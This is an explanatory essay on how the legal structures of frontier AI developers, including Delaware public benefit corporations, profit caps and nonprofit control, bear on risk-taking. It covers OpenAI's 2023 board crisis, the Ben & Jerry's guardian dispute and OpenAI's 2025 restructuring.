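# Corporate governance of frontier AI developers and the management of high-risk technology

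## How a company's legal form bears on the risks it takes

Corporate governance is the set of rules that determines who makes a company's decisions, whose interests they must serve, and who can replace them. It matters for frontier AI developers, which train AI models at or near the highest existing level of capability, because their products could harm people who never bought them. Their governance varies widely. Meta is an ordinary corporation whose founder holds most of the votes. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit company under it. At Anthropic, a body of trustees with no financial stake elects a majority of the directors. OpenAI and Anthropic chose their unusual forms largely out of concern for safety, according to *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024). The theory was that a developer focused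 only on profit will make unsafe choices whenever they bring in more money.

States and investors have organised dangerous businesses in many ways, from the chartered East India companies to nuclear operators and banks, and frontier AI developers can be compared with them. The comparison requires a few ideas from company law. Most of those below come from Delaware, the US state where most large American companies are incorporated.

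### Who decides

Shareholders own a company but do not run it. They elect a board of directors, and only they, not the other directors, can remove a director, as Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* explains. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages the business or directs the people who do. In practice, the board hires a chief executive to run the company day to day and usually has the power to dismiss that person, as the law firm Hodgson Russ notes in *Gorman v. Salamone*.

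The founders can change much of this in the charter, the company's founding legal document (in Delaware, the certificate of incorporation). For instance, they can create several classes of shares, and the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter allows a class to carry full votes, limited votes or none. Companies commonly use this freedom to issue dual-class shares, some of which carry far more votes than others, usually to keep founders in control. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, the Delaware judge Laster (2024) describes how this works at Meta. The publicly traded shares have one vote each, and insiders hold another class with ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg owns 13.6% of the company's equity but controls a majority of the votes, so he can, in effect, replace the board on his own.

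Investors have more direct control in a young private company. Venture capital firms usually ask for board seats and for preferred shares, which carry extra rights such as vetoes over major decisions. Fan and Nguyen (2025) write in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that a group of such firms often ends up with most of the votes, which gives them a say over who runs the company, what it spends and whether to sell it.

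Creditors have no votes, but a lender can attach conditions to a loan, and a company that is about to break them will find it hard to refuse the lender's next proposal. MPower Financing, a student-loan company, ran short of cash in early 2025 and risked falling below the minimum balance in its loan agreements. Two existing lenders offered new financing. The deal allowed them to raise their combined holding from about 25% of the common stock to nearly 85%, according to *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026).

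A supplier can have the same kind of power over a company that cannot easily replace it. AI developers need enormous amounts of computing power, which few firms can provide, and researchers whom rivals want to hire. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, uses the word "superstakeholders" for employees and suppliers who also have a large stake in a startup's future profits. Its main example is OpenAI in November 2023, when staff and Microsoft brought back a chief executive whom the board had just dismissed. The chapter criticises AI developers for building defences against shareholders but leaving these other groups unconstrained.

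### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully, to the company and to the people the law specifies. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, those people are the company's shareholders. James McRitchie, who sued Meta's directors, wanted the court to read this duty more broadly. He argued that most investors spread their money over the whole economy, so a board that raises Meta's profits by damaging the rest of the economy makes its own shareholders poorer. Institutions held 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares in June 2023, and the law requires many of them to diversify.

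Laster dismissed the suit. Directors serve the shareholders as investors in that one firm, whatever else those investors may own. The opinion is frank about the consequence. A factory that switches to a cheaper and dirtier process keeps all of the extra profit, while the pollution spreads over the neighbourhood and its owners feel little of it. Economists call such a cost to outsiders a negative externality. Laster regards company law as a poor tool for dealing with it, partly because firms that disliked a stricter Delaware could incorporate in another state, and leaves the job to regulation. There is one firm limit: directors may not knowingly break the law for profit, even when the fine would be smaller than the gain. (They also have a duty of oversight, which obliges them to set up and heed a system for monitoring the company's gravest risks.)

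None of this forces a board to take every profitable risk. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess decisions that directors make with care and without a conflict of interest. A board that delays a product for more safety testing can nearly always argue that an accident would cost shareholders more than the delay. *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) interprets the Meta ruling to mean that judges will not compel directors to limit harm to society, but that directors may choose to do so as long as shareholders tolerate it.

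Limited liability also protects owners from most of the consequences of a disaster, because shareholders can lose only what they invested, whatever harm the company does. If the damage exceeds the company's assets, victims go uncompensated for the rest. Economists call a firm in that position judgment-proof. Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that a firm with less at stake than the harm it might do has too little reason to be careful.

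### The forms AI developers have used

In an ordinary corporation, shareholders choose the board, the board owes its duties to them, and they can lose no more than they invested.

A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders. It must put any surplus back into its stated purpose, and its directors owe their duties to that purpose. The sitting directors usually choose their successors, which keeps investors out but leaves few people able to correct a board that goes wrong. Typically only a fellow director or the state's attorney general can sue, as *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out. A nonprofit also cannot raise money by selling shares. OpenAI hoped to fund its research with donations, but they did not cover the cost.

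In 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that capped the return investors could receive. The nonprofit's board kept the final say. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (2025) gives the cap as 100 times the investment, so an investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. The paper repeats a journalist's objection that a limit so high might as well not exist.

Anthropic chose to be a public benefit corporation (PBC), and OpenAI's for-profit arm became one in 2025. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. It can sell shares like any other company, with no limit on investors' returns. Delaware introduced the form in 2013.

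### What Delaware asks of a public benefit corporation

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of those the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. The law does not rank or weight these interests. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

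Directors owe no duty to the affected people as such, so a person whom the company has harmed cannot sue over a failure to balance interests, and neither can a charity that cares about the stated benefit. Only shareholders can, and only if they hold enough stock, alone or together. At a private company the threshold is 2% of the shares, which is $2 billion of stock if the company is worth $100 billion. At a listed company it is 2% of the shares or $2 million of stock, whichever is less, so for a listed company of the same value the threshold is a thousand times lower.

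Directors have a strong defence against shareholders who do get to court. The law treats directors as having met their duties if their decision was informed and disinterested and was "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director who has no conflict of interest but fails to balance interests properly has not, for that reason alone, acted in bad faith or disloyally. Those are the two findings most likely to cost a director money.

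The reporting duty is also weak. At least every two years, the company must give its shareholders a statement on how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The board sets the objectives, chooses the standards for measuring progress, and assesses the company against them. The company does not have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require that. A developer could comply without mentioning any accidents or failed safety tests if its board chose standards that leave them out.

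For thirteen years no court ruled directly on what PBC directors owe. The first decision came on July 29, 2026, and concerned the student-loan company MPower, a PBC. Shareholders complained that the directors who approved the lenders' deal had not looked hard enough for a better price. In an ordinary corporation, directors who sell control must seek the highest value reasonably available for shareholders, a rule known as *Revlon* after a 1986 takeover case. The court held that this rule does not bind PBC directors, who have other interests to weigh, and dismissed the claims. It left open whether judges might examine the sale of a PBC more closely in a future case. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco conclude in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that a disinterested and informed board with a rational purpose should have significant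 protection and flexibility.

Under the ruling, a safety-minded board could turn down a rich but reckless buyer without fear of losing in court. The same protection covers a board that informs itself, weighs the danger to the public and still chooses the money. The plaintiffs were shareholders who argued about price and did not challenge how the directors had weighed the public benefit. McDonnell and Rozenshtein, writing before the ruling, thought that a company could treat its public purpose as a pretext and that little in the legal form would stop it. The decision does not resolve that concern.

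### A gamble worth taking for the owners only

The effect of limited liability is easier to see with numbers. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion can run a project that gains $20 billion with probability 95% and causes $500 billion of harm with probability 5%. If the harm happens, the firm pays what it can and is wiped out. In billions of dollars, its owners expect

0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 100 = 19 − 5 = +14,

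while society as a whole, owners included, expects

0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 500 = 19 − 25 = −6.

Owners who care only about money will go ahead. The $20 billion difference between the two results is the expected loss to victims that the bankrupt firm could not cover (5% of $400 billion). The owners' calculation would be the same if the harm were $5 trillion, because they can lose at most $100 billion.

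If a profit cap limits the owners to $4 billion of the gain and the other $16 billion goes elsewhere, their expected return is $3.8 billion − $5 billion = −$1.2 billion, and they decline the project. If the firm is worth only $20 billion, the same capped owners expect $3.8 billion − $1 billion = $2.8 billion, and they accept again. The table shows who would gain and lose if the project went ahead.

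| Expected result, $bn | Owners | Whoever receives the excess | Victims left unpaid | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm worth 100, owners keep 20 | +14.0 | 0 | −20.0 | −6.0 |
| Firm worth 100, owners keep 4 | −1.2 | +15.2 | −20.0 | −6.0 |
| Firm worth 20, owners keep 4 | +2.8 | +15.2 | −24.0 | −6.0 |

Whether owners take a risk depends on how much of the gain they keep relative to what they could lose. At these odds, they accept the risk if the gain they keep is more than one nineteenth of the firm's worth, about 5.3%. A profit cap therefore restrains a firm with a lot to lose much more than a thinly capitalised one, which has little of its own money behind its risks. Owners can sometimes create thin capitalisation deliberately by placing a dangerous project in a subsidiary with few assets.

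The cap can also block projects that would benefit society. If the possible harm were $100 billion instead of $500 billion, society would expect to gain $14 billion from the project, but the capped owners would still turn it down. If returns above the cap go to a nonprofit that also controls the firm, and the nonprofit's directors think mainly of the good they could do with the money, the expected $15.2 billion gives them a reason to approve the project. And a cap like OpenAI's applied to an investor's total return, not to each project. Investors kept their full share of every extra dollar until they came near 100 times their money, so until then the first row of the table applies to them.

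Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, assessed how thinly capitalised real developers are by asking which of them a $20 billion liability would ruin. That is roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one firm. On figures from mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon would have survived easily. Many startups would probably have gone bankrupt, and the survival of OpenAI and Anthropic might have depended on whether investors would put in more money. Valuations have changed a lot since then, and $20 billion is much less than the harm in the example. A $500 billion liability would have exceeded the entire value of any startup Trout looked at, including OpenAI, then valued at $300 billion.

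Even so, Trout concluded that a lack of assets is not the industry's main problem, which went against the author's own earlier work. The simple model leaves too much out. (Later evidence from banks, chemical plants and nursing homes gives a better idea of how large the effect of liability is in practice.)

The example's most obvious omission is competition. In the example, owners who decline the project neither gain nor lose, but in a race they may lose because a rival moves ahead. If standing still would cost the $100 billion firm $2 billion, its capped owners will prefer the project's expected loss of $1.2 billion and run the project after all. For a startup burning through its cash, falling behind is probably a more vivid threat to survival than a rare disaster. And if the rival runs the same project anyway, the public gains little from one firm's refusal.

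The example also leaves out that a company's owners may not be the people who decide. Executives often hold their posts for only a few years and answer for quarterly results, so an accident that is unlikely in any one year will most likely happen after they have left. Investors with a stake in the whole economy, such as those McRitchie had in mind, would bear part of the $400 billion themselves and might want the project stopped, but at a company with dual-class shares they do not have the votes to stop it.

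Finally, some of the people in charge believe that the fate of humanity depends on who builds advanced AI first. Trout asks whether Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash against a major accident, and guesses that they would not. Such beliefs may lead a founder to refuse a profitable gamble for fear of catastrophe, or to accept a losing one because they think a rival would be worse. Founders may also be overconfident, since nobody knows the true odds. In the example, the project is bad for society at a 5% chance of disaster and good for society below about 3.8%, so if the true chance is 5%, a founder who sincerely underestimates it by little more than one percentage point would go ahead with a harmful project believing it to be good for society.

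### Permission, duty and power

A board can be allowed to put safety first without being required to, and even a board that is required to can lack the power to do it.

Permission to pursue safety is the easiest thing for a company's legal form to give its directors. Directors of an ordinary corporation already have this permission to a large extent, as long as they can connect safety with the shareholders' long-run interest. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) don't need to make that connection, and since the MPower ruling this has been true even when they sell the company.

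A legal duty to put safety ahead of revenue is harder to find than permission to do so. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) "can and must" balance stockholders' financial interests with other interests, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (2026), but a board that weighs safety and then ranks it below revenue has still balanced them. A nonprofit's directors have a stricter duty to its purpose, but very few people can enforce it. Founders who want a stronger duty could write one into the charter. For example, the Delaware Code lets a PBC's charter treat a failure to balance these interests as a breach of the duty of loyalty, which would expose directors to much more serious claims.

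A company's charter only partly determines how much power its leaders have under pressure. Zuckerberg has the votes to slow Meta down for the sake of safety but no duty to do so. In 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had a duty to its mission and clear legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, but its decision to do so was reversed after five days. MPower's directors were free to turn the lenders down, but the company was about to break the terms of its loans. A board's ability to stop a profitable and dangerous project also depends on who can replace the directors, how long the money will last, and whether the staff and the suppliers of computing power could carry on elsewhere.

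## OpenAI from nonprofit to the dismissal of its chief executive in 2023

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and other engineers and investors founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. OpenAI (2015) announced that it would advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Backers pledged $1 billion, of which the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. They wanted AI to spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely", according to the press release reproduced that day in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015). The phrase on OpenAI's website is now "as possible".

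In 2018, OpenAI published a set of principles called its Charter, which is separate from the nonprofit's legal charter. In it, OpenAI gave its mission as ensuring that everyone benefits from artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it meant AI that works largely on its own and does most economically valuable work better than people. OpenAI also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any other project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. The typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

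The promise was meant to discourage racing, since a developer that expects to join the leader has less reason to cut corners to catch up. But OpenAI kept all the necessary judgements for itself, including which rivals were safety-conscious, how close they were and what helping them would involve, and it is hard to see who could have held it to its word. The new principles that OpenAI published in April 2026 no longer include the promise, according to Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*.

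### The capped-profit company and Microsoft's money

By early 2019, OpenAI's leaders had decided that they needed billions of dollars for computing and staff. In March they moved most of the organisation, then about 100 people, into a new partnership under the nonprofit, which OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each investor and expected later caps to be lower. The forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”* relays press reports from 2023 that the cap would instead rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in about four years. OpenAI had not acknowledged the change.

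The cap was meant partly to share the proceeds and partly to reduce danger. OpenAI explained in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it did not want an incentive to capture unlimited value and so risk deploying something catastrophic. Capping investors' returns at as high as 100 times their investment leaves most of that incentive in place.

OpenAI's nonprofit board governed the partnership, and every investor and employee signed an agreement that the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial interest in the partnership, and those who did could not vote when the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. These restrictions applied to the board and did not limit what employees or business partners could do if they disagreed with it.

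Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. According to the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, as retold in 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), the prospect of that money affected OpenAI's research. Several Microsoft executives favoured the deal, but Bill Gates had doubts. He was not impressed by OpenAI's game-playing systems or its robotic hand, and wanted a research assistant that could read books and answer questions about them. OpenAI's closest product was the language model GPT-2, so its researchers set out to train a larger one, partly to win Gates over. After the deal, some of the team around Dario Amodei, who later left to co-found Anthropic, thought that Microsoft had received more access to the technology than Altman had told them.

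In January 2023, Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI. The nonprofit kept its legal authority, and Microsoft had no seat on the board. Fortune (2023), whose reporters had seen documents on the deal, was therefore legally wrong to write that OpenAI would in effect hand control to Microsoft until it had repaid more than the capital. By March 2024, Fortune (2024) put Microsoft's total investment at $13 billion.

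### Five days in November

OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. Altman was chief executive, Brockman was president and chaired the board, and Sutskever was chief scientist. The other three came from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. None of the three held equity in OpenAI.

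That autumn, Sutskever gave the board a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct. According to some of the accounts collected in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026), much of the material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive.

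On Friday 17 November, Altman joined a video call from a Las Vegas hotel, and Sutskever told him he was being dismissed. OpenAI (2023) then announced the decision publicly, saying that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the directors' work. The board also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay on as president. Fortune (2023) reported that he resigned within hours. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported that three more people left that day, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki.

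The directors negotiated with Altman over the weekend of 18 and 19 November. In text messages that became evidence in court in 2026, he complained that they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". On Sunday they announced that they stood by their decision, and they replaced Murati, who was by then working for Altman's return, with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. In one of the 78 messages that Murati and Altman exchanged between Sunday evening and Monday morning, she told him that the directors "don't care if everyone quits", as long as he had no control over AGI.

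On Monday 20 November, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, according to Good Morning America. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also offered to hire the rest of OpenAI's staff. More than 700 of the 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Murati was the first to sign. Sutskever, who had told Altman three days earlier that he was fired, also signed.

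On Tuesday 21 November, the board agreed to take Altman and Brockman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, joined as chair, along with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Microsoft gained a nonvoting observer seat. In March 2024, Altman rejoined the board with three new directors who had held senior posts at the Gates Foundation, Sony and the grocery delivery company Instacart. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, later testified that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience of safety. Sutskever and Murati left OpenAI in 2024 and each founded an AI company.

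### Why the legal power was not enough

The directors had the right to dismiss Altman. No shareholder could vote them out, and the law firm that later investigated found that they had acted within their discretion. The dismissal failed because OpenAI could not operate without people and equipment that the directors did not control.

Employees held equity that they had had few chances to sell. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, outside investors began to pull out of deals to buy shares from staff after the dismissal and considered valuing the shares at zero. In February 2024, after Altman's return, employees were able to sell shares to the investment firm Thrive Capital at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. The outside directors held no equity, which kept personal financial interest out of their judgement but also meant that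 the people resisting them had far more to lose.

OpenAI also depended on Microsoft's servers, and a substantial part of Microsoft's investment probably consisted of credits for using them. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off. Nadella denied under oath that he had demanded Altman's return. According to *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026), Nadella said Microsoft was trying to stabilise OpenAI while making contingency plans to hire Altman and the staff.

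Those plans made the staff's threat believable. Hundreds of people who resign together usually cannot count on finding equally good jobs together, but Microsoft's offer let them move as a group, keep their chief executive, and continue using Microsoft's computers. If they had left, the board would have kept legal control of OpenAI but lost almost all of its staff.

A director who cared only about safety had reason to give in at that point, since the same people would otherwise have built similar technology without a nonprofit overseeing them. Some employees reasoned this way. According to a report carried by SarkariForms, Campbell told the jury that she signed the letter because she expected Microsoft to be even less devoted to safety and thought Altman's return was the best way to keep OpenAI from disintegrating.

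The board's handling of the dismissal made things worse. It acted quickly, without warning Microsoft and other important parties or letting Altman answer the complaints. It then gave employees little more than one vague sentence of explanation. McCauley heard at the time that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". The directors had counted on Murati, whose complaints had helped to persuade them. But *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reported that Murati wanted Altman to remain chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Toner testified that Murati would not tell her team how much her own conversations with the board had mattered. According to Toner, Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and did not realize that her own position would decide it.

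The same board, with the same legal powers, might have won if it had settled matters with Murati first, given the staff its evidence and spoken to Nadella before the announcement. Fewer employees might then have signed the letter, though the board would still have been asking them to risk a great deal of money on its word.

### Was it about safety?

In December 2023, a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI released in March 2024, they found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, finances or statements to customers. They also concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI did not publish the full report,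 as OODA Loop (2024) noted, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers distinguished the loss of trust from concerns about safety. The board that commissioned the review was also formed under the deal that brought Altman back.

More evidence emerged in April and May 2026, at the trial of Musk's suit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission (the jury found against him). McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She said they had also begun to doubt whether the nonprofit was exercising meaningful oversight of the for-profit company, just as the stakes for safety were about to rise. RTÉ reported that Sutskever had spent about a year gathering evidence of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying". He also worried that Altman's behaviour did not favour the safe development of AI, and called the dismissal a "Hail Mary".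 Shivon Zilis, a former director, said the board had voiced extreme concern that OpenAI had released ChatGPT in 2022 without any communication with the board.

Some of the alleged falsehoods were about safety checks. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026), Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes two earlier incidents. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also did not mention that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval.

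Other complaints had little to do with safety. The directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned OpenAI's $175 million startup fund, though he said he did not profit from it. Murati's September 2022 list of grievances was mostly about chaos, shifting priorities and executives going behind one another's backs. She told the court that her concerns had been "completely management related". Altman spoke of "misunderstandings" and testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board," as ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported.

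Several of these witnesses had an interest in the outcome. Murati and Sutskever now compete with OpenAI, Zilis has four children with Musk, and Altman was defending his job. But Murati's list and Sutskever's memo predate the dismissal, so the accusations were not invented for the trial.

WilmerHale's finding and the directors' testimony can be reconciled. Safety was probably an indirect reason for the dismissal, though it may well be true that no particular dangerous product prompted it. Outside directors don't run safety tests and have to rely on executives to tell them the results. If they cannot trust the chief executive's account of which tests took place, they cannot supervise safety, even if every product so far has been harmless. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, similarly said that if Altman had released a model without a safety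 review and told others that none was required, the board could not accept it even if the model turned out to be safe.

### Drift toward profit

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* takes the idea of amoral drift from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who were writing about listed companies. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a clean company and plans to make it more profitable by polluting. Each small shareholder might prefer the company to stay clean, but sells because one person's shares will hardly affect the result. Directors who want to keep control expect this and start polluting before anyone bids. A founder can try to prevent this with special charter provisions, dual-class shares or a board like that of a charitable foundation.

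OpenAI and Anthropic built defences of this kind, but according to the chapter, employees and suppliers who hold stakes in their profits are harder to resist than shareholders. Shareholders who object to a decision can sell or sue, whereas skilled researchers can leave and suppliers can cut off computing power. Employees paid only in salary would favour a stable company over a risky one, because they would lose their jobs if it collapsed and gain little if it triumphed. Equity makes risk more attractive to them by giving them a share of the gains. OpenAI could hardly have avoided paying with equity, since startups rarely have enough cash to pay for scarce staff and computers.

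The five days in November fit this argument, as do some events before and after them. In her 2022 document, Murati wrote that the company's most often cited goal was $100 million in revenue and that Altman did not mind how the company reached it. Campbell saw OpenAI turn from research towards products, and in 2024 the company broke up both teams that worked on long-term safety. OpenAI has also dropped its promise to step aside for a safer rival.

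It is much less clear that employees' equity caused the change. The chapter presents its account of November 2023 as speculation. Campbell signed the letter out of fear for safety, and employees without equity might also have signed to save their jobs and their work. In Murati's list, the commercial pressure comes from the chief executive rather than the staff. The case for Microsoft's influence is stronger. OpenAI would have needed outside money and computing power however it paid its employees, and Microsoft's wishes affected OpenAI's research as early as 2019.

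If the chapter is right about equity, a developer could change how it pays staff. It could give them more shares if the company meets safety targets, but safety is hard to measure, and the usual award covers three years while some dangers may take decades to appear. It could also pay them in cash raised from bonds that it need not repay if it keeps to its mission, or from cheap loans that turn into shares if it abandons the mission. Both kinds of financing would require investors who care enough about the mission to accept worse terms, and there are few of them. The chapter concludes that if citizens think AI poses serious threats, they should not leave the problem to companies. Toner and McCauley took much the same view in a May 2024 article for the Economist, arguing that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself (Fortune, 2024).

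### Guardians who do too much

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), the law professor Jesse Fried and the doctoral candidate Idan Reiter, both at Harvard, worry that what they call mission guardians may go too far in protecting a company's purpose. Mission guardians are people whom investors did not choose but who can override them to protect that purpose. Because they answer to nobody and lose nothing when the company suffers, they may harm investors and even defeat their own purpose. Fried and Reiter agree that guardians can also do too little, which is the usual criticism, because they gain nothing from a fight and face constant pressure from founders, investors and staff.

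Their main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to a group of independent directors who would choose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission" and "brand integrity". For about twenty years the two sides settled their disputes in private. In July 2021, the independent directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that made and sold its ice cream in Israel. They considered sales there inconsistent with the mission.

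Opponents of the decision organised counter-boycotts. Several US states sold almost $1 billion of Unilever holdings from their pension funds, according to Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*. An activist investor intervened, the directors and Unilever fought several lawsuits, and Unilever's chief executive resigned. Unilever's shares fell by 8% in the first week and by more than a fifth over six months, a loss of $20 billion to $26 billion, far more than Ben & Jerry's had ever been worth.

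The directors did not get what they wanted either. In 2022, Unilever overrode them and gave the Israeli licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories it controls, where sales might otherwise have ended with the licence. In 2025, Unilever spun off its ice-cream businesses, so the directors can no longer impose costs on it.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors nearly wiped out the investors' stake, Altman returned, and the directors who had opposed him lost their seats. Sutskever, Murati and other researchers whom Fried and Reiter regard as among the most safety-minded later left. They write that OpenAI "may well have been rendered less safe" and argue that the 2025 restructuring does little to reduce the risk of another such crisis. They prefer Anthropic's arrangement, under which a large majority of shareholders can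 remove the guardians.

The parallel between Unilever and OpenAI is weaker than it looks, even financially. Attributing the whole six-month fall in Unilever's share price to the ice-cream dispute would require an estimate of what else moved the price in that period. OpenAI's investors came close to disaster but avoided it, and three months after the chief executive's dismissal the company was worth nearly three times as much as the year before.

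The claim that the directors made OpenAI less safe depends on what would have happened if they had done nothing. Amodei and others had already left to found Anthropic without a crisis like this, so some of the later departures might have happened anyway. Murati is an awkward example of a safety-minded researcher driven out by the board's failure, since she described her complaints as managerial and campaigned for Altman's return. The loss of Toner and McCauley is easier to trace to the dismissal. Even so, a board that keeps a chief executive because it is afraid to act may not provide much safety.

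In both cases, the guardians failed because others could overrule them. Unilever found a way around the independent directors, and OpenAI's staff and Microsoft forced the board to retreat. Fried and Reiter conclude that these guardians had too much power, but the same events could show that they had too little. Fried told Gioino that guardians whom investors can dismiss will back off when investors strongly object. A reform that gave investors this power would prevent a repeat of November 2023. It would also bring about the result that *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* warns of, because guardians who back off under pressure cannot stop a project that is dangerous and very profitable.

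Two failures are weak evidence for a general rule. Fried and Reiter did not choose the cases selectively, since they count only three companies that have ever had guardians of this kind, and the third, Anthropic, has not yet faced a comparable test. But even if such arrangements failed only a quarter of the time, two out of two would fail by chance one time in sixteen. Ben & Jerry's also ran for two decades before its public crisis. Neither case has a comparison group of similar companies with ordinary boards, which also have disasters.

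The count also depends on a narrow definition. Companies owned or controlled by foundations are fairly common in several European countries. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reviews research finding that they do relatively well financially and seem to be socially valuable. The studies also suggest that such a company is less likely to abandon its purpose for profit if the foundation's directors are somewhat independent of its managers. In November 2023, three of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit were executives of the company they were supposed to supervise.

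## OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring

In December 2024, a year after Altman's return, OpenAI proposed to take its business out of the nonprofit's hands. The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) and run itself, while the nonprofit would keep some shares and pay for work in health care, education and science. Under that plan, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the nonprofit would have had no more say over OpenAI than any other minority shareholder. (Not For Private Gain is a coalition of lawyers and campaigners who opposed the plan.)

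OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object to its restructuring. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a charity, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings of Delaware opened a review in October 2024, when the plan was known only from news reports, and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. Rob Bonta of California ran a parallel investigation. In May 2025 OpenAI gave way and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

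The two offices negotiated for five more months and obtained 20 commitments. On 28 October 2025, Jennings declared that Delaware had no objection, and Bonta told Fortune (2025) that California would not oppose the plan in court. OpenAI then completed its "recapitalisation", which turned its for-profit arm into a new company, OpenAI Group PBC. The settlement falls between the old structure and the first proposal.

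| | 2019 to 2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Settlement of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Always | No | On safety and security only |
| Nonprofit's control | Runs the company | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints directors, can halt releases |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profit above the cap | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares |
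| Nonprofit governs AGI once it exists | Yes | No | No |
| Attorneys general can supervise | Yes, through the nonprofit | Hardly | Yes, through the nonprofit and the commitments |

### Who owns the company and who picks its directors

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company, a stake that *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) valued at about $130 billion. Microsoft received roughly 27%, and employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%, according to *State of OpenAI 2026* (Dev Newsletter, 2026).

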